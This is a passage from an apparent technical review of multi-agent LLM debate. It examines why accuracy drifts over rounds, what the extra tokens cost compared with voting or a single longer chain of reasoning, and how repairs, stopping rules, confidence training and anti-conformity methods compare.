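#### Detecting and repairing drift

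Becker and colleagues also built a detector that works without the correct answer. It uses the same model as the agents to compare the solutions from two consecutive turns and judge whether the newer one is worse. On MMLU-Pro, it caught 57% of the losses, but only 15% of its alarms were correct.

These rates imply that about 24 of every 1,000 turns contained a loss. The detector would catch 14 of them and raise 78 false alarms. It was right 91% of the time, but a detector that never raised an alarm would have been right almost 98% of the time.

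The researchers tested two repairs. In one, a fourth agent gives the group feedback on how to improve the discussion, using the list of problems above. In the other, the agents redo the turn. Out of 373 debates on MMLU-Pro, an average of 49.0 had a loss at some point without a repair, compared with 39.7 with feedback and 35.7 with redone turns.

Becker and colleagues state that feedback repaired 31% of the drifting debates, but these counts give a reduction of only 19% for feedback and 27% for redone turns. The test also used the correct answers to decide when to step in, so only turns that had gone wrong got a second chance, and some would have improved by luck. Redoing a turn worked at least as well as targeted feedback, which suggests that many losses came from unstable answers.

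A fairer test combines the repairs with the detector. The table shows percent accuracy on MMLU-Pro after the first and seventh turns. Under consensus, the agents edit a shared draft instead of voting.

| Model and decision rule | No repair | Feedback agent | Redone turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, voting | 60.3 → 55.7 | 63.3 → 60.1 | 59.0 → 56.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, consensus | 59.7 → 57.5 | 60.8 → 56.7 | 61.2 → 57.8 |
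| Qwen2-7B, voting | 42.9 → 39.2 | 40.2 → 39.4 | 42.3 → 38.1 |
| Qwen2-7B, consensus | 43.6 → 41.2 | 41.9 → 39.5 | 39.7 → 35.7 |

The feedback agent looks most useful for Llama with voting, where final accuracy was 4.5 points higher than without repair. But the debates with feedback were already three points ahead after the first turn, before the detector had two solutions to compare. With Qwen2-7B and voting, accuracy fell much less with feedback, mainly because those debates started out less accurate, and final accuracy was almost the same as without repair. Under consensus, debates with feedback ended slightly less accurate than those without it. Accuracy fell between the first and seventh turns in all twelve cases, so neither repair stopped the decline.

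## What do extra rounds cost, and what else would the same tokens buy?

Every extra round uses tokens that could instead go toward more independent answers or longer reasoning by one agent. A ten-round debate among three agents can easily use as many tokens as 87 independent answers, so comparing it with a vote among only three answers gives the debate a much larger token budget.

### Counting the tokens

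The token count includes both the prompts a model reads and the answers it writes. Suppose $N$ agents debate a question of $Q$ tokens, and every answer is $L$ tokens long. In round 0 each agent reads the question and writes an answer, so plain voting uses $N(Q + L)$ tokens.

If agents read only the previous round, each one reads $Q + NL$ tokens per round (including its own last answer) and writes $L$. The total up to round $T$ is

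$$C_{\text{previous}} = N(Q + L)(T + 1) + N^2 L\,T,$$

which grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If agents read the whole transcript, each one reads $tNL$ tokens of answers at round $t$. Adding these up gives

$$C_{\text{full}} = N(Q + L)(T + 1) + N^2 L\,\frac{T(T + 1)}{2},$$

which grows with the square of the number of rounds.

With three agents, a 200-token question and 300-token answers, plain voting takes 1,500 tokens, or 500 per answer. The table shows how many tokens debate uses and how many independent answers the same tokens would produce.

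| Last round | Tokens, previous round only | Independent answers instead | Tokens, full transcript | Independent answers instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,700 | 11 | 5,700 | 11 |
| 3 | 14,100 | 28 | 22,200 | 44 |
| 5 | 22,500 | 45 | 49,500 | 99 |
| 10 | 43,500 | 87 | 165,000 | 330 |

The example leaves out instructions and assumes that answers stay the same length and that no debate stops early. Real designs can also fall between the two formulas. *S²-MAD* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for standard debate that seems to describe agents that keep all their own earlier answers but only the other agents' latest ones. Ten rounds of such a debate would take 84,000 tokens in the example.

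Reasoning models write a long chain of thought that the other agents usually don't see. If each answer in the example took 5,000 tokens of hidden reasoning, ten rounds would add 165,000 written tokens under either design. The amount the agents read would then matter much less than the number of answers they generate.

#### Price and delay

Token counts overstate the price of a debate, because providers usually charge several times more for a token the model writes than for one it reads. Many also discount cached text, which is the beginning of a prompt that the model has already processed in an earlier call.

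Suppose a written token costs five times as much as a token read for the first time, and a cached token costs a tenth as much as a token read for the first time. Without caching, ten rounds cost about 16 times as much as plain voting if agents read only the previous round, and 40 times as much if they read the full transcript. Caching lowers the full-transcript cost to about 18 times that of voting, because each new prompt starts with the old transcript. It hardly helps agents that read only the previous round, because almost everything after the question is new each time. The quadratic cost of rereading the transcript is therefore mostly a problem for systems that don't cache or that change the start of the prompt every round.

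Caching does little to reduce the time needed to write the answers. Agents can answer in parallel within a round, but they can't start the next round until the slowest has finished. Ten rounds take at least as long as writing eleven answers one after another (33 if three agents take turns), while 87 independent answers could in principle be written at once.

### Measured costs

Bertalanič and Fortuna counted tokens for groups of ten agents. According to their summary, debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as self-revision, although the lowest ratio in their table is 2.2.

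| Benchmark and model | Self-revision: read | Self-revision: written | Debate: read | Debate: written | Ratio of totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 3,060 | 2,336 | 15,812 | 2,428 | 3.4 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 8,174 | 2,533 | 20,432 | 3,384 | 2.2 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 2,970 | 2,365 | 15,342 | 2,467 | 3.3 |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 3,391 | 2,779 | 15,089 | 2,312 | 2.8 |
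| MMLU-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 8,582 | 4,249 | 20,470 | 8,160 | 2.2 |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 3,429 | 3,580 | 15,777 | 2,946 | 2.7 |

Reading accounts for more than 90% of the extra tokens in every row except Ministral's on MMLU-Hard, where agents also wrote nearly twice as much. Qwen's ratio on GSM-Hard would fall from 3.4 to about 1.9 at the illustrative prices above.

These counts probably cover one revision round, not a whole debate. Each agent read extracts of up to 140 tokens from nine others, or 12,600 tokens across ten agents, which is close to the 12,752 tokens of reading that Qwen's debates on GSM-Hard added. If the counts do cover one round, a complete debate with two revision rounds would use roughly 38,500 tokens, still about three times the 12,900 for self-revision.

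Hao and colleagues report averages over all 4,900 questions, but their GPT-4o agents revised their answers on only 1,040. Dividing the total extra tokens by 1,040 gives a better idea of how many extra tokens a revision takes.

| Method | Tokens per question, all questions | Extra tokens per revised question |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 700 | – |
| Plain voting, five agents | 3,500 | – |
| Self-revision | 4,469 | 4,600 |
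| Debate, answers only | 4,522 | 4,800 |
| Debate, answers and reasoning | 7,019 | 16,600 |

The paper reports that full debate used 57% more tokens than self-revision for the same joint accuracy. Both totals include the 3,500 tokens used for the initial vote. In the revision step alone, debate used 3.6 times as many tokens as self-revision. Skipping questions on which the agents already agreed saved far more tokens than any change to the prompt could have. Debating all 4,900 questions would have taken about 20,000 tokens per question, assuming the skipped ones needed answers of similar length.

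Token use grows linearly in longer debates, as the formula predicts. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran debates among eight GPT-4o-mini agents in *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?* Each agent read the previous round's answers from two randomly chosen others. Debates used 12,360 tokens per question when stopped after round 2 and 57,380 when continued to round 13. Average accuracy on five benchmarks was 77.3% after 2 rounds and 76.9% after 13.

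The newer GPT-5.6 Luna showed a similar pattern on three of these benchmarks. It averaged 82.0% at round 2 and 79.3% at round 13, which cost more than four times as much. GPT-4.1 was an exception on GSM8K, where its accuracy rose from 91.3% to 96.0%. The extra cost is much more certain than any change in accuracy, because differences of a few points may be noise. Most of the scores look like averages over three runs of about 50 questions, although the paper mentions five runs.

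### More answers instead of more rounds

Adding more answers to a majority vote raises accuracy on questions the agents usually get right and lowers it on questions they usually get wrong. If each agent is right 60% of the time on a yes-or-no question, a vote among 11 independent answers is right 75% of the time, and a vote among 87 is right about 97% of the time. If each agent is right only 40% of the time, those figures fall to 25% and 3%, so exchanging arguments could help most on questions the agents usually get wrong.

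*If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) compared five debate methods with a vote among independent answers. The study used four models and gave each debate method about six model calls per question. The table shows the GPT-4o-mini results for the standard debate procedure of Du and colleagues. ARC-Challenge contains school science questions, and AGIEval questions come from human exams.

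| Accuracy (%) | One step-by-step answer | Vote | Standard debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 80.7 | 82.1 | 74.7 |
| MMLU-Pro | 62.8 | 66.3 | 62.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 82.9 | 83.8 | 80.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | 93.5 | 93.9 | 90.8 |
| AGIEval | 66.4 | 67.1 | 64.3 |
| GSM8K | 93.6 | 95.7 | 94.9 |
| MATH | 72.9 | 74.0 | 75.4 |

Debate scored lower than the vote on six of the seven benchmarks, and on average it scored lower than a single step-by-step answer. Comparing methods at equal numbers of calls also favours debate, because its later calls have longer inputs. In the three-agent example, two answers from each agent take 5,700 tokens, while six independent answers take 3,000. Zhang and colleagues found that changing the number of agents or rounds rarely reversed the result, and that the vote used additional tokens more effectively.

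But part of the gap may come from the prompts. The vote used answers from agents told to think step by step, while each debate method kept the prompts from its original software. On MMLU, telling a single agent to think step by step was enough to raise its accuracy from 65.3% to 80.7%. A fairer test would give the debating agents the same instruction.

Debate did win in some cases. On MATH, the standard procedure was 1.4 points ahead of the vote, and another debate method was two points ahead. A simple majority vote doesn't work for programming, because two correct programs rarely have identical text. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, AgentVerse, a system in which a further agent checks the work, scored 85.6%, compared with 78.0% for a single step-by-step answer. But on MBPP, another programming benchmark, AgentVerse scored 58.9% and the single answer 62.3%.

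In arithmetic tests with a 2023 model, Du and colleagues also found that debate did better than a vote over the same number of answers. Voting is therefore not always the better choice, but it is on most of the question-answering benchmarks tested.

### One longer chain of reasoning

The same tokens could also all go to a single agent. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave single-agent and multi-agent systems equal limits on thinking tokens, which exclude the prompt and the final answer. In their version of debate, two agents answer and criticise each other once, and another model call combines the results. They also tested an ensemble, in which several agents answer independently and a judge picks one answer.

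The questions came from FRAMES and MuSiQue, two benchmarks that require combining several facts. The table shows average accuracy for Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Limit on thinking tokens | Single agent (%) | Debate (%) | Ensemble with judge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 38.0 | 31.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
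| 2,000 | 42.1 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 42.0 | 41.1 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

With a limit of 100 tokens, which is too little for useful reasoning, debate clearly beat the single agent. The debaters' answers and critiques don't count towards the limit, so the debaters may have done some of their reasoning in them. At 1,000 tokens the single agent led by three points, and at 10,000 the two were almost equal.

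The results differed between models, which the averages don't show. At the largest token limit, the single agent scored higher than debate in all four comparisons that used open models, by up to 5.7 points. Debate scored higher in all four that used Gemini, by between half a point and three points. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue, debate scored higher than the ordinary single agent at every limit from 500 tokens up, for example 47.0% to 41.9% at 5,000 tokens.

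However, a single Gemini agent tended to stop reasoning long before it reached its token limit, so the single agent and the debate did not use equal numbers of tokens. When Tran and Kiela prompted the single agent to analyse the question more fully before answering, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score at the 5,000-token limit rose to 45.5%. Much of debate's advantage at that limit probably came from making the model reason for longer.

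They also offer a theoretical argument. If $C$ is everything a single agent has in its context, $M$ is the messages that agents produce from it and $Y$ is the right answer, then

$$I(Y; C) \geq I(Y; M),$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Messages can lose information about the answer but can't add any. This is true, but it only shows that an ideal reader of the full context would do at least as well. Real models make mistakes with information they have, which is why a vote among several copies can beat one of them. The inequality therefore can't settle how a real model should spend its tokens.

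Tran and Kiela also tested Qwen3-30B with damaged context. When they masked 70% of the context's tokens or replaced them with random ones, a chain of agents working through the question in steps did better than a single agent. The test didn't include debate.

The single agents that Bertalanič and Fortuna told to check their work used far fewer tokens than debate. On MMLU-Hard, Qwen used 619 tokens this way, compared with the 17,401 reported for debate, and was six points more accurate. On GSM-Hard, it used 630 tokens compared with 18,240, but debate was 15 points more accurate. The study didn't test a vote among 28 or 29 of these single-agent answers, which would have used about as many tokens as debate.

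### Reading less

In debates with short answers, most of the extra tokens come from reading, so several methods try to shorten what agents read. One replaces the answers with a summary, which improved accuracy in Du and colleagues' larger groups, but writing the summary also uses tokens. In the three-agent example, a round in which agents read the previous answers takes 4,200 tokens. If a separate call condenses those answers into one shared 300-token summary, and each agent reads it along with its own last answer, the round takes 4,700. With ten agents, the summary would reduce the total from 35,000 tokens to 14,500.

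Sparse communication, where each agent reads only some of the others, saves tokens even in fairly small groups. *Improving Multi-Agent Debate with Sparse Communication Topology* (2024) reports accuracy equal to or better than that of full debate with far fewer tokens. When Bertalanič and Fortuna let Qwen agents read two others instead of nine, token use on GSM-Hard fell from 18,240 to 8,251, with practically no change in accuracy. This was still more than the 5,396 tokens used for self-revision.

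Accuracy seems to depend little on which agents are linked. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, fixed neighbours, random partners and links learned from training questions all gave average accuracies between 76.3% and 76.9%, with nearly identical token use. Every version linked only some pairs of agents, so the experiments don't show whether linking all of them would have been more accurate.

Dividing agents into subgroups similarly limits how much each one reads. In GroupDebate, which Tillmann describes, agents debate within small groups and share only summaries with other groups. With twelve agents in three groups, each agent usually reads four answers per round instead of twelve.

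Zeng and colleagues combine subgroups with a filter. An agent doesn't receive responses whose answer matches its own or one it has already received, and it skips the round if no responses are left. In tests with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-3.1-8B, the method used up to 94.5% fewer tokens than standard debate, and accuracy fell by less than 2%. It also used up to 87.0% fewer tokens than GroupDebate, and up to 81.7% fewer than a vote among independent answers.

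These are the maximum savings, and the actual amount depends on how often agents agree. On an easy question, all the agents may give the same answer, so none needs to read the others' responses. The filter also hides how many agents support each answer, which could reduce the influence of a wrong majority but removes useful evidence when the majority is right.

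## When do further rounds help, and what limits the decline?

In a few experiments, accuracy rose as the agents kept debating. The most striking cases come from optimisation problems, where agents can run their solutions on a computer, and from groups that combine a strong model with weaker ones. Researchers have also tried to keep accuracy from falling in longer debates, for example by protecting the agents' first answers, training agents to judge arguments or ending debates sooner. Several of these methods beat ordinary debate, but few studies compare them with plain voting that uses the same amount of computation.

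### Optimisation problems with a solver

In *From Soliloquy to Agora*, two teams of agents, one running on GPT-4o and the other on DeepSeek-V3, each turn a written problem into equations and a program. Solver software then runs each program to find the best value the equations allow. If the two values differ or a program fails, the teams read each other's work and revise it, for up to three rounds.

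In *From Soliloquy to Agora*, debate seems to have added about two percentage points to accuracy on a benchmark called ComplexLP. The paper reports a rise of 25 points after one round, from 54.1% without debate to 79.3%, and a final score of 81.1%. But 54.1% is also the score of GPT-4o answering directly, without the debating teams' procedure or their memory of solved problems, and another table gives the teams 79.3% and 78.4% before they debate. The percentages fit a set of 111 problems, so the gain over the better team was probably two problems.

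The results on IndustryOR, a set of problems from industry, show the same oddity. The score was 71.0% after one round and 74.0% after three, but the DeepSeek team had scored 71.0% before any debate. On the easier NL4Opt benchmark, accuracy fell from 93.4% at round 2 to 92.5% at round 3.

There is better evidence for debate on a set of especially hard problems, where the teams scored 32% and 63% alone and 70% after debating. Both teams started out wrong on 34% of these problems, and debate corrected about a quarter of them. A judge that picks one of two finished solutions can't do this. When only one team started out right, debate kept the right answer in 26 of 30 cases, compared with 23 and 16 for two judge models. (These counts imply starting scores of 42% and 60%, which don't match the reported ones, so the exact figures are uncertain.)

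The solver helps less than it might seem, because it can show that a program runs but not that it describes the right problem. In one published example, the task is to buy cans of paint as cheaply as possible. GPT-4o's program bought whole cans for $78.00, while DeepSeek's allowed fractions of a can and reached $68.06. The solver accepted both. In round 1 each team adopted the other's approach, so they still disagreed. They swapped back in round 2 and did not agree on whole cans until round 3, so the extra rounds helped in this case.

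### A strong agent among weaker ones

Accuracy also rose over four rounds in the *When Order Matters* pilot test, which used 50 GPQA-Diamond questions. Each group had two copies of a weaker model and one stronger model, and the agents took turns. The main experiment used ten pairs of models and four benchmarks.

| Average accuracy | % |
|---|---|
| Weaker model alone | 41.3 |
| Stronger model alone | 62.3 |
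| Debate, stronger model speaks last | 66.4 |
| Debate, stronger model speaks first | 68.8 |

Several rounds may have helped these groups because the two weak agents hold the majority, so the strong agent's answer can win only after at least one of them adopts it. In one example, the agents had to say what determines the standard size of a key, a small metal part that fixes a wheel to a shaft. Both weak agents chose the thickness of the key. The strong agent, instructed to resist weak arguments, correctly chose the diameter of the shaft. The weak agents switched to this answer the next time they spoke.

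Debate beat the strong model alone by 4.1 to 6.5 points. The strong model is a better baseline than plain voting, which would be too easy to beat because two copies of the weak model would often outvote the strong one. But each debate used twelve answers, four of them from the strong model, and the study doesn't compare debate with a vote among several answers from that model.

Mixing models is not enough to make debate work. Wynn and colleagues found that accuracy often fell in mixed groups, especially those that included Mistral. A strong agent helps only if it persuades the weaker agents more often than they persuade it.

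### Are hard questions the common factor?

Zhu and colleagues argue that debate helps most on hard questions, where agents start with a wider range of answers. They had five copies of a model debate up to round 4. The table compares these debates with a vote among five independent answers.

| Accuracy (%) | Qwen2.5-7B, vote | Qwen2.5-7B, debate | Llama-3.1-8B, vote | Llama-3.1-8B, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
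| GPQA | 33.5 | 33.9 | 29.0 | 31.6 |
| Formal logic | 54.8 | 57.1 | 53.2 | 54.4 |
| HellaSwag | 76.2 | 69.8 | 68.6 | 66.7 |
| MMLU | 76.4 | 72.7 | 71.1 | 68.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 80.8 | 72.7 | 71.8 | 68.8 |
| Professional medicine | 80.6 | 73.4 | 80.9 | 77.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 88.0 | 88.2 | 83.2 | 80.2 |
| GSM8K | 90.8 | 84.7 | 87.0 | 85.0 |

Debate scored higher than the vote for both models only on the two hardest benchmarks. Chance could explain each of these gains, since the main GPQA set has 448 questions and the formal logic set has 126. The table gives more support to the idea that debate does less harm on hard questions than to the idea that it helps on them. Some reduction in harm is expected, because a group that is often wrong has fewer correct majorities to lose. In a larger comparison, Li, Duan and colleagues found that debate did worse than a vote on GPQA for all five of their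 models.

The link between varied first answers and gains from debate is also weak. Across 26,624 debates, the correlation between the number of different first answers and the gain was 0.070 for Qwen and 0.019 for Llama. Both are statistically significant because the sample is so large, but even the higher one explains only about 0.5% of the variation in gains.

So the favourable cases have no single proven cause. In the optimisation study, debate tended to help most on hard problems. It also helped two systems that used different methods but both ran on GPT-4o, raising average accuracy to 70.7%, from 58.9% for the better of the two. Agents therefore don't need to run on different models for debate to help. Every test used a solver, so the study can't show how much the solver contributed. The results suggest that debate is most useful when agents can produce a solution that none of them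 had at the start, since a vote can only choose among existing answers.

### Protecting the first answers

In Kaesberg and colleagues' default debates, agents often polished the first speaker's draft instead of proposing their own ideas. The researchers tried two remedies on StrategyQA, using Llama 3 8B.

In All-Agents Drafting, every agent writes its own solution before the usual discussion. In Collective Improvement, agents also start independently, but then see only the solutions from the previous turn and exchange no other messages. The researchers also tested a prompt asking agents to be critical, and a version in which agents shared their reasoning but not their final answers. The table includes a measure of how similar the agents' final answers were in meaning.

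| Method | Mean accuracy (%) | Reported change (points) | Similarity of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default debate | 58.3 | – | 0.888 |
| All-Agents Drafting | 62.8 | +3.3 | 0.870 |
| Collective Improvement | 65.7 | +7.4 | 0.845 |
| Critical prompt | 59.4 | +1.1 | 0.843 |
| Reasoning only | 51.9 | −6.4 | 0.916 |

The means for drafting differ by 4.5 points, not the reported 3.3, and the paper doesn't explain why.

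Kaesberg and colleagues conclude that more varied answers improve accuracy, but the critical prompt made answers as varied as Collective Improvement did, and accuracy rose by only 1.1 points. Disagreement is probably more useful when it comes from independent reasoning than when models are prompted to disagree.

Both successful methods largely restore the independent first answer that every agent already gives in the standard procedure of Du and colleagues. They are worth using in debates where agents take turns, but their results don't show that debate beats plain voting. The agents exchanged several rounds of messages before voting, so a comparison at equal compute would need a vote among at least nine independent answers, which the study doesn't include.

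#### Choosing varied answers on purpose

Zhu and colleagues go further by choosing first answers that differ from one another. The model writes ten candidate answers, and a simple procedure picks five that cover as many different answers as possible. With this selection, the chance that at least one of the five was correct rose from 79% to 91% for Qwen and from 74% to 90% for Llama.

The weakness of this method is that it discards how often each answer came up. Suppose seven of the ten candidates give the right answer and the other three each give a different wrong one. The method picks one candidate for each of the four answers and then one more, so the right answer gets at most two of the five places. A vote among the original ten would have chosen the right answer.

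Zhu and colleagues' proof that this selection helps assumes that a debate is more likely to succeed when it starts with more distinct answers. The example shows that this assumption can be false if the extra answers replace copies of the right one. On the full MMLU benchmark, debates with varied first answers scored about two points below the simple vote for both models.

### Giving more weight to confident answers

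In the counting model, giving more weight to confident answers helps only if those answers are more often right. Language models tend to be overconfident, so Zhu and colleagues first trained their agents to give honest scores from 0 to 10. If $w$ is this score converted to a number between 0 and 1, and $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward for confidence is proportional to

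$$z \log w + (1 - z)\log(1 - w).$$

An agent that is right 70% of the time on some kind of question gets the highest average reward by reporting a confidence of $w = 0.7$. A second reward, for being right after reading the others' answers and confidence scores, trains agents to use those scores.

The next table averages the results over six benchmarks, leaving out formal logic and professional medicine because they are part of MMLU.

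| Average accuracy (%) | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard debate | 70.3 | 66.7 |
| Vote among five independent answers | 74.3 | 68.5 |
| Debate with varied first answers | 74.9 | 69.5 |
| Debate with confidence training | 75.5 | 70.9 |
| Debate with both | 76.0 | 70.8 |
| Varied first answers, training without confidence reward | 74.0 | 70.0 |

Debate with confidence training beat the vote by 1.3 points for Qwen and 2.5 for Llama. The debates used 25 answers per question and the vote used five, so the two methods didn't use equal compute. The debates also had the advantage of trained models, while the vote used the original ones. A vote among the trained models would show whether the debates add anything.

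The last row is a partial control, with similar training but no reward for accurate confidence scores. Adding that reward raised accuracy by about two points for Qwen and one for Llama, so the scores seem to carry useful information. The method also has an advantage over a general instruction to resist others, because an agent can still change its mind when a more reliable agent disagrees. But it could spread mistakes faster on questions where the agents are confidently wrong.

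### Training agents to judge arguments

*Learning from Self-Debate* trains a model directly on disagreements among its own answers. The model writes eight solutions to a mathematics problem. The software picks one with the most common answer and one with the second most common, then shows them to the model in random order. The model gets a reward both for solving the problem alone and for solving it after reading the two solutions.

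After ordinary training on mathematics, a group of five Qwen3-8B-Base agents became slightly less accurate with one round of debate, falling from 54.2% in the round 0 vote to 53.6%. After debate training, the group's accuracy rose from 56.7% to 61.6%. These figures are averages over four benchmarks, and nearly all the gain came from the three small ones. On the largest, MATH500, the debate-trained group went from 88.0% to 88.2%. Two of the small benchmarks, from the AIME competition, have 30 problems each, so one problem is worth 3.3 points, although the researchers averaged five runs.

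The paper also reports votes among 32 independent answers, which use roughly as many tokens as one round of debate. In that round, five agents write ten responses in total and each reads five, so if the question is short, the round takes about as many tokens as 35 independent responses. The table shows the average for the three small benchmarks, all with debate-trained models.

| Average accuracy (%) | Vote among 5 | Debate, 5 agents, round 1 | Vote among 32 |
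|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 21.7 | 23.8 | 26.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 43.3 | 48.3 | 51.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.3 | 52.7 | 57.1 |

The larger vote beat debate for all three models. Debate looks better if reading a token costs a fifth as much as writing one, because it then costs about the same as 15 independent responses, but the paper doesn't report a 15-response vote. Debate training also improved plain voting, raising Qwen3-8B's accuracy with a 32-answer vote from 48.8% to 57.1%.

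Even agents that criticise well gain less from each further round. In the paper's extension of the counting model, an agent's expected belief in the right answer rises at round $t$ by

$$\frac{\delta}{S + tC},$$

where $S$ is the total of the agent's starting counts, $C$ is the amount added per round, and $\delta$ measures how much better the agent's critique is than its current belief. If $S = 5$, $C = 6$ and $\delta$ stays at 0.3, round 1 adds 2.7 percentage points and round 5 adds only 0.9. Meanwhile the agents become more alike, so the vote corrects fewer mistakes. The measurements fit this account. On the three small benchmarks, accuracy rose early and then fell, both with and without debate training.

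#### Debating in training and answering alone

Debate can also take place entirely during training. In *Debate, Train, Evolve*, Srivastava, Bi and colleagues (2025) had three agents debate until they agreed or reached a limit, then, without needing an answer key, trained a single model to reproduce the group's answer.

Their prompt asks each agent to look for errors in its own reasoning, criticise two other responses and then revise. An agent that changes its answer has to add a reasoning step that no agent has used yet. This requirement is meant to prevent simple copying, though an agent could meet it with a new bad argument.

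After one cycle of training, the single model scored higher than the three-agent debate in 25 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark. On GSM-Plus, a harder variant of GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B scored 55.6% at first, 60.8% in debate and 66.2% alone after training. The extra computation for debate is then needed only during training. However, the model may also learn the group's shared mistakes. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B fell from 90.7% to 88.3%, and models with fewer than 3 billion parameters lost accuracy after a second cycle.

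### Ending the debate sooner

If later rounds do harm, a debate could stop before they begin. Liang and colleagues described an early system that could do this in 2023. Two agents argued, and a judge model could end the debate once a good enough solution appeared. More recent methods use agreement, statistical tests or trained models to decide when to stop.

*Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* (2026) compares several such rules. One ends the debate once an answer has a majority, another once all the agents agree, and a third once the entropy, a measure of how spread out the answers are, falls below a threshold. With five agents and two possible answers, the entropy is 0.97 bits for a three-to-two split, 0.72 for four to one and 0 if all the agents agree. Under another rule, GPT-5-mini scores each agent's argument on eight qualities, such as evidence and logical structure.

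The majority rule is close to plain voting. If it applies from round 0, every question with a majority ends there with the answer a plain vote would give, and only the rest go to debate. This protects correct majorities and saves tokens, but it also prevents debate from correcting a wrong majority.

A different weakness of waiting for unanimity is that agents can agree on a wrong answer. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) found that debates with this rule usually ended at round 0 or 1. Agents agreed by the final round on 88% to 98% of questions, depending on the subject. When they agreed before the final round, they were right 68% to 95% of the time, also depending on the subject.

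The paper proposes a conformal rule instead. The method uses questions with known answers to calibrate a set of plausible answers that includes the right one about 95% of the time. The system acts when only one plausible answer remains, and can send other questions for review. The conformal rule settled fewer questions than the unanimity rule but was more accurate on those it settled. Part of this gain comes from leaving out difficult questions, so it doesn't show that the debates improved. A system could also send questions with a close vote at round 0 for review, without holding a debate.

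*Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) adapts a statistical test that medical researchers use to decide when a trial has enough data. After each round, the test is applied to a judge's scores to determine whether the debate should continue. This can save tokens, but if the judge scores a persuasive wrong answer higher than the right one, the debate will just end on the wrong answer sooner.

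#### When to stop and which answer to choose

*Meta-Moderator* (2026) trains one model to decide when to stop the debate and what the final answer is, and tests the two functions separately. The table shows its results for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over five benchmarks.

| Method | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Trained moderator stops the debate and chooses the answer | 57.3 |
| Moderator stops the debate, a judge model chooses | 54.1 |
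| Moderator stops the debate, majority vote chooses | 52.3 |
| Fixed length of three, moderator chooses | 51.9 |
| Untrained moderator does both | 52.7 |

Most of the advantage disappeared when the moderator did only one of the two jobs, so good timing alone was not enough. A trained moderator is also an additional model, which could just as well be used to choose among independent answers.

A stopping rule also can't undo harm from the first exchange. In the debates that Li, Liu and Yuen studied, most of the correct majorities that were lost began to collapse in round 1. Stopping is often most effective before the debate starts, but this is safe only if the rule can identify which first answers are reliable.

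### Discouraging conformity

*Free-MAD* (Cui, Fu and colleagues, 2025) uses a single exchange. It tells agents that some of the others may be trying to mislead them, and that they should change an answer only if they see clear evidence that it is wrong. It chooses the final answer by a points system rather than by the last vote alone. An answer gains points when an agent gives it, keeps it or switches to it, and loses points when an agent abandons it. Later changes count less because they are more likely to come from conformity.

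Suppose three agents start with A and two with B, and one A agent then switches to B. A final vote chooses B. In the Free-MAD score, the first answers count fully and what happens in round 1 counts half. If the weights are otherwise equal, A and B tie, so the result depends on the weights the designers choose. The score also relies on the assumption that a change is usually an improvement, but in the GPT-4o experiments only 38% of changes made during self-revision led to the right answer.

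Cui and colleagues describe conformity with a formula in which the probability of an answer $r$ is proportional to

$$P_{\text{in}}(r)\, e^{\beta S(r)}.$$

Here $P_{\text{in}}$ is the agent's independent belief, $S$ measures how well the answer fits what others have written, and $\beta$ is positive for an agent that conforms and negative for one that goes against the others.

The table shows the probability that an agent answers correctly when it has a 60% belief in the right answer, where $S$ is the share of other agents that give an answer.

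| | Three of four others are right | Three of four others are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Conforming, β = 2 | 80% | 36% |
| Independent, β = 0 | 60% | 60% |
| Anti-conforming, β = −2 | 36% | 80% |

Resisting a correct majority hurts as much as resisting a wrong one helps. Capable agents usually form more correct majorities than wrong ones, so a general rule against conformity could easily do more harm than good. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that agents can become too stubborn on simple tasks and offer a second version that allows conformity. They also expect the critical prompt to improve the agents' own reasoning, which the example leaves out.

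Cui and colleagues report that Free-MAD is more accurate than existing debate methods on eight benchmarks. It uses fewer tokens than a longer debate because it has only one exchange, but even one exchange among three agents can use as many tokens as eleven independent answers. The results therefore don't show that Free-MAD is more accurate than a vote using the same number of tokens. Choi and colleagues took the opposite approach and recovered much of the accuracy lost in debate by tying agents more closely to the majority.

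#### Resistance in the right agent

In the mixed groups in *When Order Matters*, the effect of resistance depended on which agent resisted. When the strong agent spoke last, instructing it to challenge the others and resist changing its answer raised the group's accuracy by 1.6 points. Giving the same instruction to the two weak agents lowered accuracy by 2.4 points. Instructing the strong agent to accommodate the others lowered accuracy by 5.1 points.

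Accuracy can also fall when the strong agent has too much influence. When the researchers also told the weak agents to be agreeable, the strong agent won more disagreements, but accuracy fell from 68.1% to 67.2%, apparently because the weak agents still had some useful corrections to offer. Accuracy was higher, at 68.8%, when the strong agent simply spoke first and the agents had no special instructions.

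#### Without knowing who is right

Hao and colleagues tested whether a system could target conformity without knowing the correct answers. They used features of the first answers, such as how many other agents agreed, to predict which GPT-4o agents would adopt another agent's answer. Given a random pair of agents, one that switched and one that did not, their method rated the one that switched as more likely to do so about 80% of the time. This fell to 66% when they tried to predict only harmful switches.

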